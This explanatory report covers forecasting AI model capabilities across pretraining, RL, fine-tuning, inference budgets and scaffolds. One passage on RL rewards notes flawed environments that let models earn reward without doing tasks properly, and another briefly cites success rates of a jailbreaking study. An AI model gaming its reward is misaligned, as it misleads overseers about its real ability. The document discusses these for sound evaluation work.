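The next table applies the formula to 100 billion unique tokens. Its last row estimates how far a curve fitted on fresh data would underpredict the loss, using the data term from the corrected Chinchilla fit by Besiroglu and colleagues. That row combines constants from two studies, so its figures are only a rough guide.

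| Passes over the data | 1 | 4 | 16 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective data, as a multiple of U | 1.0 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Value of the last pass, compared with fresh data | 100% | 85% | 38% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Underprediction of the loss | 0 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.035 |

Muennighoff and colleagues trained one 8.7-billion-parameter model on 178 billion unique tokens and another for four passes over 44 billion, and the second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. By 40 passes, though, the curve for fresh data predicts an improvement that the model can't get from repeated text. Scarce data also changes the best way to split compute between model size and training tokens. With 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule recommends reached a lower loss because it made more passes.

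The true error can be larger than the table suggests. In the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, extra passes eventually stop helping but never do harm, yet some of their models got worse partway through training, including ones that made 44 passes. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for this overfitting. Strong weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, reduced the penalty by about 70%. A forecast for repeated data therefore needs to specify the weight decay as well as the number of passes. *Practical Scaling Laws* also notes that the loss predicted by the Chinchilla formula grows without limit as unique data shrinks, when it should level off at the loss of an uninformed guess.

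Often only part of a training mixture is scarce. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2,000 runs that mixed small amounts of text, such as German or mathematics, with plentiful general text. Loss on the scarce text was lowest after as many as 15 to 20 passes over it. The paper contrasts this with the common advice to stop at four passes, but that advice is about how long repeated data stays almost as good as fresh data, which is roughly four passes. When no more fresh data exists, further passes can still lower the loss. Larger models overfit after fewer passes but still reached lower losses.

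Scarce data can also make the small experiments that developers use to choose a data mixture misleading. Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens of textbooks and wants them to make up 10% of a 160-billion-token run. The model will train on each textbook 16 times. In a 10-billion-token pilot with the same mixture, it trains on each one only once, so textbooks look more valuable than they will be in the final run. The developer can correct this by giving the pilot only a sixteenth of the textbooks, so that each one is again used 16 times.

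Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy in *Repetition Mismatch*, using Wikipedia articles as the scarce source and a 1.17-billion-parameter model. An ordinary pilot with a sixteenth of the tokens missed the best share of web text by 85 percentage points, and the adjusted pilot missed it by 10. The team came within about one point by extrapolating the trend from ordinary pilots of four different lengths, but those pilots together used 94% as many tokens as the final run. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, the adjustment made a single pilot less accurate.

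### Synthetic data

Developers can also generate new text with a model. Patel and Han say that the laboratories use synthetic data widely, but they did not test whether it can enlarge a corpus without hurting performance. In the mixture study by Shukor and colleagues, which included models that learn from images and captions, the formulas' predictions of loss on machine-written captions were off by about 6%, the largest error for any kind of data in the study. This suggests that loss on synthetic data may be harder to predict, but it doesn't show how much a synthetic token helps training.

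A developer could estimate the value of synthetic text the way Muennighoff and colleagues did for repeated text, by replacing part of the fresh data in the pilots with synthetic text and finding how many fresh tokens would give the same loss. The pilots would have to cover several model sizes and several amounts of synthetic text, because its value might decline as more is used, as happens with repeated text. The developer would also need test scores from the pilots, since synthetic text is new training data and can change the scores that models get at a given loss.

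## Checking for changes in the training objective

Even a perfect loss forecast can predict test scores poorly if the developer changes the training objective. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, while reinforcement learning (RL), which is used to train the reasoning models that have appeared since September 2024, rewards it for good answers. Because RL comes after pretraining, the base model's loss can't reflect what the model learns from RL.

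### From predicting text to earning reward

During pretraining, every token counts equally, whether it belongs to the key step of a proof or to a cookie notice. In RL, the model writes its own text and learns from how that text is scored. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) starts from a common method in which the model writes 16 answers to each mathematics problem and a program scores them. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The method subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each answer's reward, which leaves 0.75 for correct answers and −0.25 for wrong ones. The update then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every adjusted reward is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

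Measuring the loss again after RL wouldn't help much, because a model can get worse at imitating ordinary text while getting better at solving problems. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be highly capable.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

The clearest evidence comes from Kaplan's December 2026 post, which compares pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's AECI. The losses and AECI scores below come from Faisal's summary in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). The last column shows Epoch AI's public ECI, with 90% intervals.

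| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.903 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | about 0.903 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | about 0.903 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
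| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |

Claude 3.6 Sonnet is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude losses aren't comparable with OpenAI's. The two indices agree closely, so the pattern probably doesn't come from Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

A forecaster who knew only GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 might have concluded that cutting the loss by 0.027 adds 10 points to a model's score. By that estimate, o3 should have scored 127, the same as GPT-4o, and a score of 149 would have required a loss of about 0.844. At the pace of OpenAI's loss improvements before 2026, reaching that loss would have taken almost three years, but OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o.

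*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to RL. That is probably right, but o1 and o3 also write out long reasoning before they answer, so some of the gain depends on extra computation during use. The loss figures also have weaknesses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's held-out set is small and that its tokeniser changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which might distort comparisons with older models. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain o3's score, because putting it on the line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would take an error of about 0.06 in the loss, more than twice the difference between those two models.

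DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, provides a cleaner pair. It built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as V3, so their base losses are identical. Epoch AI puts V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7, with intervals that don't overlap. RL didn't need much compute to have this effect. Khatri and colleagues note that R1-Zero, a closely related model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.)

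Pretraining still matters. Pachocki argues that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, beat GPT-4o by 10 points. Faisal quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound, and the table fits this. A forecaster can therefore use a predicted loss to estimate the least a model will probably be able to do, provided that the developer post-trains it competently. Forecasting the score itself also requires an estimate of what post-training will add.

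### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov estimated how quickly that addition grows, using 19 reasoning models with public weights and known base models. They have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. The regression was

ECI = a + b·L + c·t

L is the base model's loss, t is the release date of the finished model, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The constant c is the yearly gain in ECI among models with the same base loss. Ivanov measured the losses on text published after every model's knowledge cutoff, so that no model could benefit from memorised text, and adjusted them for differences between tokenisers.

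The fit had an R² of 0.90 and gave c = 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). If two models had equally good base models but were released 18 months apart, the later one would therefore score about 10 points higher. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% of that rate (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar for losses on web text, code and miscellaneous text, so it doesn't seem to depend on recent models having seen more code in training, which is a common criticism of OpenAI's loss figures.

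RL accounts for only part of the 6.9 points. The constant c captures every improvement over time apart from the base loss, and these could include better examples for fine-tuning, longer reasoning and more practice on benchmark-style questions. If newer models also tend to have lower losses, the effects of time and loss are hard to separate with only 19 models. The 52% is only roughly a share of frontier progress, because it is the trend among all 19 models divided by the trend among record-setting ones. Restricting the analysis to a single laboratory could change the estimate considerably, although 52% stayed within the error range each time. Ivanov also warns that the result may not apply to closed models.

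The closed models in Kaplan's comparison improved much faster at a fixed loss. OpenAI's gained 22 points in eleven months, and Anthropic's gained 10 in the eight months between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. One likely reason is that Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump when a developer first adds large-scale RL. Extending this jump at the same yearly rate would probably make a forecast too high. A forecast based on Ivanov's figure would be too low for a developer that had not yet added large-scale RL.

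Developers may also have made the change at different times. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger observes that OpenAI's ECI trend became about twice as steep in 2024 and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and suggests that Anthropic may simply have started large-scale RL for reasoning later. A simple version of this explanation is hard to reconcile with the Sonnet scores, which had already risen substantially by February 2025 at a nearly constant loss. Outsiders can't settle the question without figures for each company's RL compute.

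### An S-shaped curve for RL

RL has scaling curves of its own. Khatri and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study them. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, of which they held out 1,000. After every 100 updates, the model tried each held-out problem 16 times, and the team recorded the share of correct attempts. They fitted this formula:

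R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after RL with compute C, which the team measured in GPU-hours instead of FLOP. R₀ is the initial pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

When C is much larger than C_mid, the formula is close to A − (A − R₀)·(C_mid/C)^B. This is a pretraining loss curve turned upside down, with a power law that approaches a ceiling, A, instead of a floor. The ceiling is as hard to estimate from early results as the floor is.

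Two invented recipes show why the ceiling matters. Both start at 30% and have B = 1.5. Recipe X has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half of its gain after 2,000 GPU-hours. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 60% but takes 5,000 GPU-hours to reach half of its gain.

| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe X | 35% | 40% | 45% | 48% | 49% | 50% |
| Recipe Y | 32% | 36% | 43% | 50% | 56% | 60% |

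A developer who compared the recipes at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose X and end up 10 points worse at 100,000. Khatri and colleagues found real cases like this. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling on its performance. Larger batches had the same two effects.

Other changes mainly affect efficiency, or how quickly a model approaches its ceiling. When the team put an older training loss called DAPO back into their final recipe, the ceiling stayed about the same but B fell from 2.01 to 1.77. If C_mid is unchanged, the model then needs about 3.5 times C_mid to make 90% of its gain, instead of 3.0 times. Extra compute can make up for lower efficiency but not for a lower ceiling.

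A change's effect on the ceiling can depend on the rest of the recipe. In the starting recipe, computing the final layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because it reduced small mismatches between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model on them. In the final recipe, ScaleRL, removing this fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. A forecaster therefore can't add up the effects of improvements from different papers, and needs to fit a curve to the recipe the large run will use.

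### Predicting a long run from its early part

In its largest test, the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model with ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 because early results made the fits less stable. The extrapolated curve closely matched the rest of the run. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, and predicted its results up to 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000. In shorter experiments, they predicted results at 16,000 GPU-hours from the first 8,000.

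These are good results for a stage of training that was known to be unpredictable, but doubling the length of a run is an easy test. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extrapolated much further. In the invented example, Recipe Y gains only 0.6 points between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, so almost any curve that levels off would predict the outcome. It gains more than 5 points between 8,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours. If real curves are similar, the shorter experiments are more informative than the largest run.

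Khatri and colleagues' forecasts also continued runs already under way, with the same model and training data, instead of predicting how a new model would perform. Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute and had a much higher ceiling, which no one could have predicted from the smaller model's curve.

Repeating a run gives slightly different constants. Three independent ScaleRL runs gave an estimated error of about 0.02, or 2 percentage points, in the ceiling, so a smaller difference between two recipes may be chance. Some recipes also became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, which a curve fitted to the stable part of the run would not predict.

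The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, the pass rate on these problems kept rising after scores on other benchmarks had stalled. In the largest run, however, scores on AIME 2024, a separate mathematics competition, improved steadily. Joint training on mathematics and code also gave predictable curves for both, but the team left agents and multi-turn tasks to future work.

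The reward can cause a similar problem, because RL improves whatever the scoring program measures. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of RL environments (tasks with a program that assigns the reward) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If a model can earn reward without doing the task properly, its reward may rise smoothly while its ability stalls. A forecaster should therefore check RL pilots on tasks with a different scoring method.

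### Where the newer RL studies differ

Researchers don't agree on the best formula. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law that several other groups use:

R(C) = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref)

Here b is the slope and C_ref is a reference amount of compute. Each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, with no ceiling. The paper argues that the flat top of the S-curve usually appears only after far more RL than most researchers can afford. Both formulas fitted the observed runs with an average R² above 0.99. Extrapolations up to twice the compute were highly reliable for mathematics and average scores, but varied more on coding and planning, where training was noisier.

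Both laws can be right over such a short distance because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight on a logarithmic axis. A line tangent to Recipe Y's curve at its midpoint overpredicts the pass rate by less than 1 point at twice the midpoint compute, about 4 points at four times, and about 10 points at eight times. Forecasting RL results beyond a doubling of compute therefore requires evidence about the curve's ceiling.

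The studies also differ in whether they hold model size fixed. Khatri and colleagues' formula applies to one model, but *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) varies the size and finds that the best size follows a power law in RL compute, as do the best batch size and learning rate. If that holds at larger scales, a developer with ten times the RL compute should change the model size, batch size and learning rate as well as extend the run. A curve from one continued run would then underestimate what the larger budget could achieve.

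*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) instead keeps total RL compute roughly constant and varies how it is divided among model size, searching for answers, learning from them and feedback. The total includes the compute used to judge answers, which can be substantial. Checking only the final answer takes little compute but provides little information, while having a second model grade each step provides more information but takes more compute. Two developers can therefore report the same RL compute but have used it quite differently. GPU-hours add another complication because better software can reduce the time that chips sit idle. Khatri and colleagues made such a change, which improved B considerably but had little effect on the ceiling.

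### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

All of this assumes that a better base model is also a better starting point for fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports exceptions in models of several sizes and architectures. Beyond some point, more pretraining made the models perform worse after fine-tuning, an effect the paper calls catastrophic overtraining. A forecaster who looked only at the loss curve would expect the longest-trained base model to give the best final model.

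The paper's explanation is that long pretraining makes a model's performance more sensitive to changes in its parameters. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, and in an overtrained model these changes do more damage to what the model has already learned. Even simple perturbations of the parameters produced the effect. The paper's theory predicts the worst damage when the fine-tuning task is very different from the pretraining task. In such cases, some damage may be unavoidable even if the developer limits how far fine-tuning moves the parameters.

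This is a particular concern for small models that developers train for a long time to make them cheap to run. According to the paper, this practice will probably make the problem worse. The paper doesn't establish how the optimiser, the pretraining data or the pretraining objective affects when the harm begins, so a forecaster can't use it to set a safe number of training tokens. A forecaster can check for the problem by saving several checkpoints near the end of a long pilot run, fine-tuning each in the same way and comparing the results.

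### A curve for each stage

A forecast for a post-trained model needs one curve for pretraining and another for RL, each with its own test, error range and measure of compute. If the developer also fine-tunes the model on examples before RL, that stage needs a separate check. Adding up the compute from all stages and extending a single curve would be a mistake, because an extra GPU-hour of RL doesn't have the same effect as one of pretraining.

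The split of compute between pretraining and RL has also been changing quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3, while the AECI score rose by 6.5 points. Better methods may have contributed to that gain, so it can't all be attributed to the increase in RL compute. RL compute can't keep growing this fast for long without a large increase in total compute. Starting from R1-Zero's share of 3.75%, two tenfold increases would bring RL compute to almost four times pretraining compute.

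Fitting a separate curve to each training stage is necessary but not enough, because the stages interact. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) observes that pretraining laws take the model's later use as given, while post-training laws take the starting model as given. It cites theoretical work that connects the two stages through coverage, the probability that the base model assigns to good answers. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, there is a 28% chance that a group of 16 answers includes a correct one, which RL can then reinforce. At a success rate of 0.1%, that chance is less than 2%, and most of the compute used on the problem is wasted.

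Pretraining can improve coverage before it visibly improves ordinary scores. Researchers measure coverage with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model with a 2% success rate on a problem has a pass@100 of 87%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studied this in chess, where models first learned from human play and then improved through RL with checkable rewards. Longer pretraining consistently raised pass@k at large k. The paper also cites an earlier study in which gains from post-training levelled off as pretraining and RL compute increased.

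The chess result may be compatible with the evidence on overtraining because the two studies tested different things. The theory of overtraining predicts the most harm when the pretraining and later training tasks differ, but chess pretraining and chess RL involve the same game. The chess study also used RL and measured success over many attempts, while the overtraining study examined fine-tuning. Longer pretraining may well both improve a model's coverage and make its parameters more fragile. Neither study shows which effect would dominate in a frontier language model.

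Fine-tuning can also change what RL achieves. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a method that collects more worked solutions for problems the model can't yet solve and fine-tunes on them. Once the model begins to solve a problem, the method moves that problem to RL and increases the number of attempts. An RL curve fitted without the extra solutions would apply to a different starting model, and the curve's ceiling might be too low.

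To forecast across training stages, a developer could take base models of several sizes and training lengths, run the same RL recipe on each, and fit an S-curve to each run. If each curve's ceiling rises smoothly as base loss falls, the developer can extrapolate both the loss and the ceiling to the larger model, with an error range that accounts for both extrapolations. If the ceilings scatter, or start to fall among the longest-trained base models, the loss forecast is not enough to predict the final score. Khatri and colleagues leave a joint law for pretraining compute, model size and RL data to future work.

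## Checking for changes in tools, prompts and computing at the time of use

A model's scores can still rise after post-training ends, even though its parameters stay fixed. Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with automatic tests. It solved about 33% of them with their simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold using the same model solved 62.2%. A forecast of 50% would have been too high for the simple scaffold and too low for the best one. Forecasters therefore have to specify both the scaffold and the inference compute.

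### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model try a task several times and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, pass@k, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

The average value of p isn't enough to predict the result for a whole benchmark. The next table shows three invented benchmarks on which a model solves 5% of tasks on the first attempt.

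| Attempts per task | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05 on every task | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% | 100% |
| p = 0.10 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 5% | 20% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| p spread evenly between 0 and 0.10 | 5% | 22% | 58% | 90% | 99% |

After 20 attempts, the model has solved 64% of the first benchmark but only 44% of the second, where it can't solve half the tasks however many times it tries. A developer who had measured only single attempts could not have predicted the difference.

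*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured such curves for mathematics and programming, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Pythia's 160-million-parameter model solved 0.27% with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, another set of software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Several attempts with a cheap model could also cost less than one attempt with an expensive model. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

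Most of the curves roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts:

−log(share solved) = a·k^(−b)

OpenAI used a similar curve to forecast GPT-4's coding results, with training compute in place of k. The curve in k fit less exactly than those for training loss, and it fit poorly for one model on a set of formal proofs. The Pythia models solved none of a set of programming-contest problems even in 10,000 attempts, so no curve could be fitted to their results.

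### Where the power law comes from

A power law is surprising here because the chance of failure on any one task, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute it to differences in difficulty between tasks. The model solves the easier tasks within a few attempts, so the remaining failures come from increasingly hard tasks and the average improves more and more slowly.

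On the third invented benchmark, for example, averaging (1 − p)^k over values of p between 0 and 0.10 gives an unsolved share of about 10/k when k is large, which is 10% after 100 attempts and 1% after 1,000. Making ten times as many attempts cuts the unsolved share to a tenth, which is a power law with b = 1. (When few tasks remain unsolved, the negative logarithm of the solved share is almost equal to the unsolved share.) The unsolved share falls exponentially on the first benchmark and levels off at 50% on the second.

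More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent b appears at large k only if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The density is flat when b = 1. When b = 0.5, nearly impossible tasks are much more common, and cutting the failures to a tenth takes 100 times as many attempts. The theory also explains why, in an earlier study of jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with a harmful request), the success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law allows. Every request had succeeded within the available attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise.

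To forecast a benchmark's score after many attempts, a developer can estimate p, the chance of success on one attempt, for each task from a moderate number of attempts, fit a distribution to those values and calculate the rest of the curve. On synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of an ordinary line fit. The method is weakest on the hardest tasks, which determine how the score changes at high numbers of attempts. In 100 attempts, a task with p = 0.001 produces no successes about 90% of the time, so it usually looks the same as an impossible task.

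### Why the answers need a checker

A correct attempt is useful only if somebody can identify it. Tests can do this for programs and proof checkers can do it for formal proofs, but ordinary mathematical answers have no such tool, and a majority vote can't find a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts on MATH from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems that Llama 3 8B solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then tried to pick one answer per problem by majority vote, a second model's ratings, or both combined. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

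A slightly unreliable checker causes the same difficulty. If p is 0.001 and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones, about ten wrong answers will pass for each correct one. Brown and colleagues found faults in real checkers. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that could give different results for the same solution, and for 35 of 122 contest problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct. Forecasters should therefore state whether they are predicting pass@k or the score of a single submitted answer, because the two can differ by more than 50 points.

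### Larger token budgets

A model can also use more tokens within one attempt, to reason for longer, run tools or correct mistakes. RL has made recent models much better at this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured the effect on six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The team, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used one scaffold throughout, which summarised earlier work when the context window filled up and let models submit new answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain over the largest budget evaluators typically use.

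| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Raised budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

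On TerminalBench, the token budget rose by less than half and all six models were still improving when it ran out, so the small gain doesn't show that they had reached their limit. HealthBench is a clearer case of a plateau, since about 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

The gains also depend on the submission rules. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. With or without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks, so a user who has no way to check answers should expect less improvement than the table shows.

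Dividing the same number of tokens among ten shorter attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, again counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. On SWE-Bench Pro it added only three points, and on FrontierMath three of the newer models did worse. Short attempts suit questions that a model can answer quickly, while long tasks may need most of the budget for a single attempt. A forecast's conditions are therefore incomplete if they include a total token budget but not how the scaffold divides it.

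More inference can partly replace training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares groups of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million inference tokens to match the score that models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300. That is 14 times as many tokens, although the paper gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times. The groups contain different models from different dates, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much extra inference is needed to make up for less training.

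The gain from each extra token also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, an agent test, the smaller one gained more. So a developer can't safely assume that the large model will benefit from extra inference as much as the pilots did.

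### When a larger budget changes the conclusion

Cybersecurity tests show most clearly how a small token budget can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

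In a separate experiment with the security company Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average, so the price of a single run was a weak reason to set a low budget. A full evaluation costs far more because it requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

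Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens also increased AISI's estimate of the best models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks takes a person 12 hours, so the higher figure is partly an extrapolation.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a person would take, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task eight times as long therefore needs about four to eight times as many tokens. Newer models are more likely to be able to finish the longest tasks, so the budget also makes progress look slower. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a horizon doubled every five months at the lower budget, it would double about every three months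 at the higher one. After a year, it would be about 14 times its starting value instead of 5 times.

These results may not carry over to other tasks. AISI notes that METR's results suggest high token budgets may not keep helping on all software engineering tasks. An evaluator therefore has to measure how performance changes with the token budget for each kind of task.

### Compute-equivalent gain

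A ten-point gain from a new scaffold on one test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues convert both into training compute in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They measure the score of a model trained with compute C when it uses the improvement, then estimate the training compute C′ needed to reach the same score without it. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

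The team calculated gains from published results. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. These are some of the estimates, which now serve mainly as history:

| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost, compared with before |
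|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tools (Toolformer) | Facts, mathematics, dates | Over 20 | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE, a language test | Over 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Many benchmarks | Over 9 | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | HumanEval | Over 10 | About 80 times |
| A second model choosing from 100 answers | Mathematics | Over 26 | 200 times |
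| Fine-tuning on human preferences (InstructGPT) | Following instructions | Over 3,900 | Unchanged |

InstructGPT's fine-tuning did not improve results on many other language tests, so its figure of 3,900 is weak evidence of a gain in general ability. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates together indicate the typical size of such gains. Multiplying the rows together could overstate the combined gain, because several of the techniques may fix the same mistakes.

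Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives a newer estimate. It fits an S-curve to the scores and pretraining compute of earlier models, then uses the curve to convert a reasoning model's score into equivalent compute. On GPQA Diamond, o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to using about 9 times as much pretraining compute. Across three science and mathematics tests, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended reasoning, Epoch AI could separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally, or roughly a factor of three each if the total is 10. This division assumes that Claude 3.7 is simply Claude 3.5 with reasoning training, which outsiders can't confirm. The gain was much smaller on some tests, such as guessing where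 a photo was taken.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes gains from post-training enhancements in a forecast of general progress. It estimates that effective compute for pretraining grows more than tenfold a year, and that with these enhancements the best models improve as if it grew more than 30-fold. The difference, a factor of about three a year, is a useful rough allowance for better techniques, but it assumes that gains on particular tests apply to everything a model does.

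The same gain adds more points at some places on a test's curve than at others. With the invented multiple-choice test and Curve A from earlier, a gain of 10 would raise a score of 38% to 53%, but a score of 67% only to 76%.

### A forecast with and without better scaffolds

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for January 2026 that separated basic from advanced scaffolds. They first compared six methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. For frontier models, predicting scores directly from release date gave a typical error of 12.5 points. Predicting a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers, and then converting that rating into a score reduced the error to 9.5 points. Replacing the Chatbot Arena rating with a combined score from several benchmarks reduced it to 8.2, but too few frontier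 models had a combined score.

Low and high forecasts for three agent benchmarks used the Chatbot Arena method. The low forecast used results from one simple scaffold with a shell, Python and a file editor, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high forecast added the best public results from other scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
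| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.73 | No forecast |

On SWE-bench Verified, the results fell between the two forecasts. Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, using a scaffold with only a shell and a file editor, and 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The forecast for simple scaffolds was more than 20 points too low, and the forecast for the best scaffolds was about 6 points too high. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not use the same limits on messages and tokens.

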